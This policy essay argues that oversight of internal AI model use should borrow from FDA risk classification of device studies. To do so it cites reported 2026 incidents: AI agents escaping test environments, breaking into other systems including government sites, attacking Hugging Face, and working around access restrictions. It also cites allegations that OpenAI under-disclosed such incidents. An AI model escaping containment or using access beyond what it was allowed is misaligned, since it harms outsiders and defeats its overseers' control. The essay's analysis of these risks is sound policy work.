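In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments or broke into other systems (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. If the numbers are right, anyone relying on OpenAI's disclosures would have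 known of about a third of the incidents.

### Risk to people who never agreed to it

The risk of a device study falls mainly on people who have agreed to take part, whereas internal use of an AI model can harm people who have never heard of it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

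Anthropic has had similar problems on a smaller scale. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after an outside contractor's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models also worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

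A definition borrowed from the device rules would therefore have to count harm to anyone, not only to "a subject." New York's law does count harm to outsiders, but its threshold is much higher. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires death or serious injury to "more than fifty people" or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An AI accident that could seriously injure 40 strangers may not meet that definition, even though a device that could seriously injure one consenting subject needs FDA's review.

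The number of people who could be harmed also matters more for AI than for devices. A device that seriously injures 1% of its subjects causes an average of 0.5 serious injuries in a study of 50 people, and rarely harms anyone else. An internal model with a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that injures 10,000 people causes an average of 10 injuries. Because 999 times out of 1,000 there would be no accident, a developer that judged the risk by its own experience would probably rate it too low.

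Consent affects how a reviewer should weigh the benefits. In many device studies, the patient who takes the risk may also get a better treatment, whereas with internal AI use the developer gets most of the immediate benefit and strangers bear part of the risk. That strengthens the case for leaving benefits out of the classification, as FDA does.

Outsiders are also poorly placed to report harm. A subject in a device study knows which clinic to call, but someone whose website is attacked may not be able to tell that an AI model is responsible, let alone which company is running it.

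FDA classifies a study by how it will use the device, and a developer could likewise give a lower class to a model that has no internet access. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be contained in OpenAI's research environment, so a class based on their planned access would have been much too low. It would be safer to classify a model by what it could do if its containment failed, much as FDA considers what would happen to a patient if a test result were wrong. This would put nearly every model with strong hacking abilities in the highest class. But developers would have less reason to improve containment, because doing so would no longer lower a model's class.
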